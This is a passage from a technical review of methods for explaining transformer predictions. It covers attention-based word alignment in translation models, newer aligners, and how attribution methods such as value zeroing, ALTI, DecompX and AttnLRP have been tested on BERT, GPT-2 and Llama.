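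Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, measured how common this problem is in models of the same design. Links to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop caused 60.6% of the errors for output words and 38.7% for input words. In each of five training runs, at least one of these two tokens had a value vector close to zero, though in one run it was the full stop rather than the end-of-sentence token.

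They then ignored both tokens and took the highest remaining attention weight. In another version, they also gave more weight to heads with larger gradients. The table compares these methods with norms and with ALTI+'s closeness score:

| Method | Link to the output word | Link to the input word |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based score | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention weight, ignoring the two final tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |
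| The same, with heads weighted by gradient | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| ALTI+ | 38.8 | Not tested |

Ignoring two tokens lowers the alignment error rate (AER) more than multiplying every attention weight by the length of its corresponding vector. The alignments therefore support using the norm-based score to discount attention sinks, but provide little evidence that it also ranks ordinary words better.

The ALTI+ result comes from layer 5 of the German–English model that Ferrando and colleagues studied in 2022. They also scored the same contribution vectors, taken after the residual connection and layer normalization, by Euclidean length. This gave an AER of 42.5, no better than the 41.4 for length in attention alone. ALTI+ therefore outperforms length because of how it scores the vectors, not because it covers more of the layer. It still does only about as well as attention weights do when the two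 final tokens are excluded.

### Choosing a layer without human links

Kobayashi and colleagues chose the best layer by its AER, which requires the human-annotated links that an aligner is supposed to replace. The average over all layers is much worse, at 68.5 with weights and 60.4 with norms for input words.

Vector lengths can guide the choice of layer without human-annotated word links. When Kobayashi and colleagues chose the layer with the largest average norm-based score, AER for input words was again 25.0. Choosing a single head this way was riskier. Four of the five models had AERs between 23.6 and 25.7, but the fifth had an AER of 77.5.

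For output words, the layer with the largest norms gave an AER of 83.0. Kobayashi and colleagues leave this contrast for future work, but it arises because the norms don't depend on which target word gets the link, so the rule picks the same layer in both settings. That layer's links correspond to the input word, so assigning them to the next word puts most of them in the wrong place.

Chen and colleagues instead compared the alignments from every layer of one model with those from every layer of a model for the opposite translation direction, and chose the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best. This selected layer 3 in both models, which was also the best layer when they checked the alignments against the human links.

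### When an alignment error is informative

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that attention weights align words poorly but largely explain the model's predictions. In their view, attention to the final tokens lets the model draw less on the source and more on the target prefix. An apparent alignment error can then be a sign that the model is relying on words it has already generated.

To test this, they added a little random noise to the embeddings of either the source or the prefix and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In one sentence, "gentlemen" depended strongly on the prefix, which ended in "ladies and", and the decoder's attention when predicting it went largely to the final tokens. They describe the same prefix dependence and attention pattern for "for" after "thanking".

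Across the test set, more than half of the attention went to the final tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 6.8% of numerals and 4.5% of auxiliary verbs. This fits the idea that predictable words require less information from the source. But the figure was 24% for nouns and 9.4% for determiners such as "the", so grammatical words don't consistently rank above content words.

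The later ALTI+ results on the end-of-sentence token support this account. However, the explanation relies on vector lengths as well as weights.

### Dedicated aligners in 2025 and 2026

Current aligners are far more accurate than anything in the German–English experiments on attention. Most compare vectors directly instead of reading cross-attention. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAlign*, use a multilingual encoder to compute a vector for each token of both sentences. They take the dot product of every source vector with every target vector and turn the results into probabilities in each direction. They then link the pairs that exceed a threshold both ways. Their German–English comparison includes these results:

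| Aligner | AER |
|---|---|
| fast_align | 27.0 |
| GIZA++ | 20.6 |
| SimAlign | 16.6 |
| AccAlign | 12.1 |
| OmniAlign | 11.0 |
| BinaryAlign | 7.8 |

Yang and colleagues tested on 208 of the 508 sentence pairs and used the other 300 for training, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. But GIZA++ scores nearly the same on both sets (20.6 and 21.0), which suggests that the smaller set isn't much easier. OmniAlign reached 12.8 before it trained on any human links, so those links aren't the main reason for the gap.

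The most accurate aligner isn't the best choice for every text. On Chinese–English, BinaryAlign's AER rose from 4.8 for single examples to 22.8 when Yang and colleagues joined five, while OmniAlign's rose only from 8.5 to 12.6 when they joined 50. Statistical methods also remain useful for languages that multilingual models barely cover. On Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy, the statistical aligner eflomal did better than SimAlign.

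Performance also depends on the model that supplies the vectors. In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026), SimAlign's average AER across six language pairs was 20.7 with vectors from the multilingual encoder LaBSE and 29.5 with vectors from a Qwen model.

The encoders of translation models can still supply good alignments. *TransAlign* (2025) uses the encoder of an NLLB translation model to transfer word labels from one language to another. On languages that both underlying models had seen in training, it scored 80.0 on average, compared with 78.7 for AccAlign (higher is better).

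Attention remains useful when a system needs word alignments while it is translating. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) applies it to simultaneous speech translation with a decoder-only language model. For each language pair, it uses the eight heads whose strongest attention agrees best with known word alignments. Selecting heads matters because much of the attention falls outside the source. In a diagnostic test, 17% fell on the source and 81% on other parts of the prompt.

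### What a good alignment proves

A low AER shows that the highest-scoring source words are the ones people would link. This is limited evidence of plausibility because AER doesn't account for the sizes of the scores or for any of the words in the prefix.

A model may correctly rely on source words that no human annotator would link to the output word. To translate "the dog" into German, it has to choose among "der", "die" and "das". An annotator links the article to "the", but the right choice depends on the gender of the German noun for "dog". A score that ranks "dog" first for "der" could therefore accurately describe the prediction, but AER would count it as an error.

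Methods that measure effects on the prediction agree less well with human links. Chen and colleagues included one that masks each source word in turn and records how much the prediction changes. From German to English, its AER was 38.1, compared with 33.3 for unshifted attention and 20.9 for shifted attention. The masking method may be noisy, or the model may depend on words outside the human links. We can't distinguish these explanations using AER.

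The best alignments from attention come from the input-word setting, where the decoder has already read the target word when it computes the attention, so that attention can't have influenced the model's choice of the word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà object that these alignments show how well the model matches a target word with its source, but explain less about how the source affects the output.

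## How the methods have been tested against model behaviour

No one knows how much each token contributed to a prediction, so researchers can't check a contribution score against a correct answer. Every test compares the scores with a substitute, such as a word that is grammatically decisive, another measurement of the model's vectors, or the effect of removing words. Which method ranks best depends partly on the substitute.

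One test compares a new method's scores with gradient scores, as GlobEnc's developers did. Mohebbi and colleagues object in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that gradient methods often disagree with one another. They recommend testing on sentences in which only one word can determine the answer.

### Sentences with one decisive word

Mohebbi and colleagues took 4,276 sentences from five datasets in BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for example, BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and the only cue is "pictures". BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, and in 99% after further training on half of the sentences, so it must use the cue somehow.

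For each layer, the researchers measured what share of a method's score for the masked position fell on the cue. Raw attention gave the cue a smaller share than random scores did. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vectors increased the share, and value zeroing increased it further throughout the network. Value zeroing also did best in RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another encoder.

BERT's accuracy doesn't show in which layers the masked position uses the cue. A method that gave the cue a high share in every layer would do best on this test, even if BERT used the cue in only two or three of them. The test also puts methods that include the residual connection at a disadvantage, because the masked token's own vector then makes up most of the total and leaves little for any other word. Adding the residual connection and normalization to the norm-based score made BERT appear to hardly use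 the cue.

### Checking the scores with a classifier

Once information from the cue reaches the masked position, the vector there should show whether the missing word is singular or plural. Mohebbi and colleagues compared the share each method assigned to the cue in each layer with how well classifiers could predict the word's number from the vector. Across BERT's 12 layers, the Spearman correlation was 0.65 for value zeroing, 0.52 for the norm-based score and 0.10 for raw attention.

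With so few layers, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The correlation for value zeroing passes that threshold and the one for the norm-based score doesn't, but the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also favours any score that gives the cue more weight in later layers, because the classifiers' success rose steadily with depth. The residual connection probably caused this rise by preserving what a vector already contains. Comparing the scores with the gain in each layer would be better, since the gain shows where new information arrives. In the further-trained BERT, the measure of success jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9 (guessing would give 1). The cue also received more weight in those layers. This supports value zeroing more directly than the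 correlation does, though the evidence comes from only two layers.

Gradient times input had a correlation of −0.96, and Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are unreliable for single layers. But the gradient at a given layer measures how much the final prediction depends on the vector at the cue's position in that layer. Once the masked position has received the cue's information, the prediction depends less on the cue's own position, so even a perfect measure of this dependence could fall as the classifiers improve.

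### Blanking out one word at a time

Mohebbi and colleagues combined the per-layer scores by rollout to get scores for the whole model, then correlated these with how much the correct answer's probability fell when they blanked out each word. In the further-trained BERT, the correlation was 0.31 for value zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI, 0.14 for the norm-based score and −0.07 for raw attention. Before the further training, value zeroing also had the highest correlation (0.26), but the norm-based score (0.19) was slightly higher than ALTI (0.17).

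Even the best of these correlations is weak, perhaps partly because of how they are measured. Blanking out any word except the cue should change little, so the ranking of the other words is mostly noise. If a score always ranked the cue first in a ten-token sentence and ordered the other nine tokens at random, its average correlation would be 0.27. A score with a correlation of 0.31 could therefore still rank the cue first nearly every time.

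Modarressi and colleagues call this test oversimplified in their paper on DecompX, because removing one word at a time can't show how words interact. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective alone may leave the prediction unchanged, so both seem unimportant. They also combined value zeroing with rollout and applied it to RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and sentence inference. The combined method performed poorly when they masked the words it ranked highest.

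Their objection is valid for film reviews but weak for the BLiMP sentences, which contain only one cue. The poor results on RoBERTa are more serious. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that the different set-ups may have contributed, since Mohebbi and colleagues had the models fill in a masked word instead of classifying a text. The problem may also come from rollout rather than the per-layer scores. However, value zeroing also removes one token at a time, so it has the same weakness as the test used to evaluate it.

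### Masking the highest-ranked words

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting the words that each method ranked highest and measuring comprehensiveness. This test assumes that the model's response to a text with gaps reflects how it processed the full text.

On short film-review excerpts (SST-2), ALTI scored 0.317 on comprehensiveness for BERT, compared with 0.223 for integrated gradients, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for rollout of raw attention. ALTI's lead over integrated gradients was larger on long reviews of businesses, at 0.255 to 0.111. ALTI also had the highest comprehensiveness for RoBERTa and for DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. On sufficiency, one version of integrated gradients tied with ALTI on the business reviews.

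Ferrando and colleagues also compared explanations across ten copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's explanations varied less between copies than those of the gradient methods. They count this as robustness because they hold that models which make the same predictions should get the same explanations. But two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and a method that ignored the model would give every copy the same explanation.

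Modarressi and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked words with [MASK] instead of deleting them, because BERT saw that token in training. They report these AOPC values for BERT (higher is better):

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
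| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX is well ahead on all four tasks. ALTI does better than integrated gradients on the two single-text tasks but worse on MNLI and QNLI, which compare texts. The result on those two is uncertain, because ALTI did slightly better on both when the researchers instead masked the lowest-ranked words, a test in which a smaller fall is better.

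In another test, a new BERT model was trained on only the highest-ranked words. With the top 20% of the words in SST-2, the new model reached 92.2% accuracy when DecompX chose the words, 88.3% with ALTI and 64.6% with integrated gradients. The original model reached 92.9% on the full text. However, high accuracy shows that the selection reveals the original model's prediction, not that the original model relied on those words. For example, if a method selects words because they support a "positive" prediction, the new model gets only the praise from a mixed review.

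### Explaining a choice between two words

For decoders, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* tests how well each method explains why a model prefers a grammatical next word to an ungrammatical one. These are the average scores for GPT-2 Small on four kinds of sentence, with an example of each (1 means that the decisive word always ranks first):

| Example | Decisive word | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Gradient length | Deletion | Random |
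|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva has scared these children | these | 0.737 | 0.646 | 0.363 | 0.350 | 0.459 |
| The grandfathers of Diana drink | grandfathers | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.617 | 0.557 | 0.488 |
| Gerald is hated by the teachers | hated | 0.386 | 0.499 | 0.751 | 0.492 | 0.381 |
| Even Danielle also leaves | Even | 0.445 | 0.417 | 0.785 | 0.663 | 0.599 |

Across all 14 sets of sentences, ALTI-Logit did best on seven, Logit on four and gradient length on two, while Logit and ALTI-Logit tied on one. Logit's four wins all came from sets like the first, where the decisive word is one or two words before the prediction. Unlike Logit, ALTI-Logit passes some of each position's contribution to earlier words. When the decisive word is so close to the prediction, it probably loses more to earlier words than it gains from later ones.

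The test assumes that the model uses the word that a grammatical rule picks out. This is doubtful in the last example, where the ungrammatical alternative to "also" is "ever". GPT-2 may give "ever" a low probability because the text lacks the negative word, such as "nobody", that normally comes before it. A score that divides credit among the words in the text can't give any to a missing word. Both Logit and ALTI-Logit do worse than chance here, but we can't tell whether the methods failed to identify the word GPT-2 used or GPT-2 didn't use the word the rule picks out.

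### A reversal between GPT-2 and Llama

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found an error in that benchmark's subject-verb sentences. The original test labelled the first subject in the sentence as the decisive word, even when it belonged to a different verb. The error affects four of ALTI-Logit's seven wins. On a corrected set of 29,000 sentences, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 for GPT-2 Small, compared with about 0.60 in the original test.

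They used the new set to compare ALTI-Logit with AttnLRP and with a standard version of LRP that holds the attention weights fixed. The table uses the same kind of score as before:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
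| Gradient length | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit scores best in both GPT-2 models, and AttnLRP scores best in both Llama models. Crediting queries and keys, as AttnLRP does, lowers LRP's score in GPT-2 and raises it in Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the two model families have similar components.

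In the heat maps for Llama, ALTI-Logit gives a lot of credit to the special token at the start of the text as well as to the subject. This may explain some of its weaker results, but not all of them. Under another measure, a method succeeds if the subject is among its top two tokens, so it can still succeed when only the start token ranks above the subject. ALTI-Logit succeeded by this measure in only 69% of cases in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 88% for AttnLRP.

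Two of the researchers had helped to develop AttnLRP, and the group had to write its own adaptation of ALTI-Logit for Llama. A flaw in that adaptation would lower ALTI-Logit's scores for Llama. AttnLRP came third on GPT-2, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. By the share of positive credit that falls on the subject, LRP is slightly ahead of ALTI-Logit in GPT-2 Small (0.367 to 0.342). Another measure is based on the assumption that the subject should get a positive score and all other words zero or negative scores. Gradient times input identifies the subject no better than chance in GPT-2 Small, yet it scores highest on this measure at 0.565, while ALTI-Logit scores 0.330. Because even the highest score is close to the 0.5 expected from random scores, and the other methods do worse than random, Arras and colleagues conclude that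 the measure's assumption about signs is inadequate.

### Removing tokens from newer language models

Jantsch and colleagues tested methods on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing token embeddings with zeros. DePass and several other methods did worse than plain attention. Integrated gradients scored a total of 14.6 on factual prompts, 61.6 on questions about a passage and 11.1 on film reviews, each below the score for the average attention from the last token. Information Flow Routes, which uses ALTI-style scores, did worse than a random order on the factual prompts and the film reviews.

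LTP had the highest total on all three tasks. The total combines two tests, one that removes the highest-ranked tokens and one that keeps only those tokens. In the removal test, attention did slightly better than LTP on two tasks. On factual prompts, the area under the probability curve was 5.3 with last-layer attention and 5.8 with LTP (lower is better). On questions about a passage, it was 17.1 with average attention and 17.7 with LTP. LTP's higher totals on these two tasks came from the second test.

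These results don't show that attention weights are reliable in general. The researchers did not remove special tokens from the factual prompts, and for the other two tasks they removed tokens only from the passage or review. This meant they never tested removing the start token, which is the main attention sink. When answering questions about a passage, the model can also often copy the answer from the text, and attention may point directly to that answer.

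Differences in how much text each method retains can also distort a comparison. Some tests remove tokens only partially, using each token's score to set how much of it to keep. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps three times as much, so its selection will tend to look more sufficient. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount. Under this control, some methods stood out for finding a small set of words that was enough to support the prediction. Others covered evidence spread across the text, and some gave high scores to many words without being selective.

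The table lists the main comparisons:

| Test | Model | Best method | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score on a cue word | BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA | Value zeroing | Rewards a high share in every layer |
| Correlation with a classifier's success | BERT | Value zeroing | Only 12 layers, and success rises with depth |
| Blanking out one word | BERT | Value zeroing | Weak correlations |
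| Deleting top-ranked words | BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT | ALTI | Texts with gaps are unusual inputs |
| Masking top-ranked words | BERT | DecompX | Rivals' scores have no sign |
| Finding the grammatically decisive word | GPT-2 | ALTI-Logit on most sets | Wrong subjects in four of 14 sets |
| Finding the verb's subject | GPT-2 | ALTI-Logit | Another measure slightly favours LRP |
| Finding the verb's subject | Llama 3.2 | AttnLRP | Testers adapted ALTI-Logit themselves |
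| Zeroing token embeddings | Llama 3.1 8B | LTP | Attention wins part of the test on two tasks |

In every row except Arras and colleagues' GPT-2 row, at least one developer of the winning method took part in the test. Developers know their own method best and choose the settings for the methods they compare it with, so an independent comparison could turn out differently.

### Why the rankings differ

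Removing words creates texts unlike those the model normally sees. BERT saw [MASK] during training, but not with half the words masked, and a language model never encounters an embedding of zeros. The model may therefore respond to the unusual input as well as to the missing words. Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding by Zaman and Belinkov that deletion tests favour methods which themselves alter the input, an effect attributed to these unusual texts. Scores from different tests also aren't comparable. On SST-2 with BERT, ALTI scored 0.317 when Ferrando and colleagues deleted words and 0.416 when Modarressi and colleagues masked them, although the two groups also removed different proportions of the text.

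Signed scores have a large advantage over unsigned scores when a test measures the probability of a single class, even if both measure the size of each word's effect correctly. Suppose "clever" adds 3 to the logit for a positive verdict, "dull" subtracts 2, and the other words add nothing. The probability of a positive verdict is then 0.73. An unsigned score ranks "clever" first and "dull" second, and masking both lowers the probability to 0.50. A signed score ranks "dull" last, so masking its top two words removes "clever" and a neutral word, and the probability falls further, to 0.12.

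When Modarressi and colleagues masked the words that DecompX ranked highest, the classifier's average accuracy on SST-2 fell to 40.8%, compared with 57.7% for ALTI. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the DecompX result suggests that the remaining words often supported the opposite class. Including the classification head helps explain DecompX's lead, since without it DecompX falls behind ALTI on SST-2.

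A poor result for a gradient method may reflect the version that the researchers chose. In their comparison, Modarressi and colleagues used the length of each token's gradient vector, which is never negative, although the gradient methods could have given signed scores because they start from the score of a particular class. Settings for integrated gradients also vary. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 steps from a baseline of [MASK] vectors, while Modarressi and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps. On long film reviews, Ferrando and colleagues got a comprehensiveness of 0.214 when they reduced each token's result to its length and 0.179 when they averaged the absolute values of its entries. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison because users normally have no correct answers with which to tune such settings.

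Rollout can also make a useful score worse. In the test by Jantsch and colleagues, averaging the last token's attention gave a total of 72.4 for questions about a passage, while combining the attention weights by rollout gave 28.9. Yet in the BLiMP tests, ALTI became useful only after rollout. A test of the whole model can't separate the quality of a per-layer score from the effect of combining the layers, so the poor results for value zeroing on RoBERTa are hard to interpret.

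A test can also resemble a method that does well on it. Value zeroing and the blank-out test both remove one token at a time. The experiment in which Cunningham and Cirone silenced value vectors similarly overlaps with their projection score. LTP scores a token by multiplying its embedding by a direction passed back from the prediction, which estimates how much the logit would change if the embedding became zero. Jantsch and colleagues test LTP by setting embeddings to zero. Resemblance doesn't guarantee a good result, though, since gradient times input makes the same kind of estimate and scored only 8.7, 29.2 and 1.7 on the three tasks.
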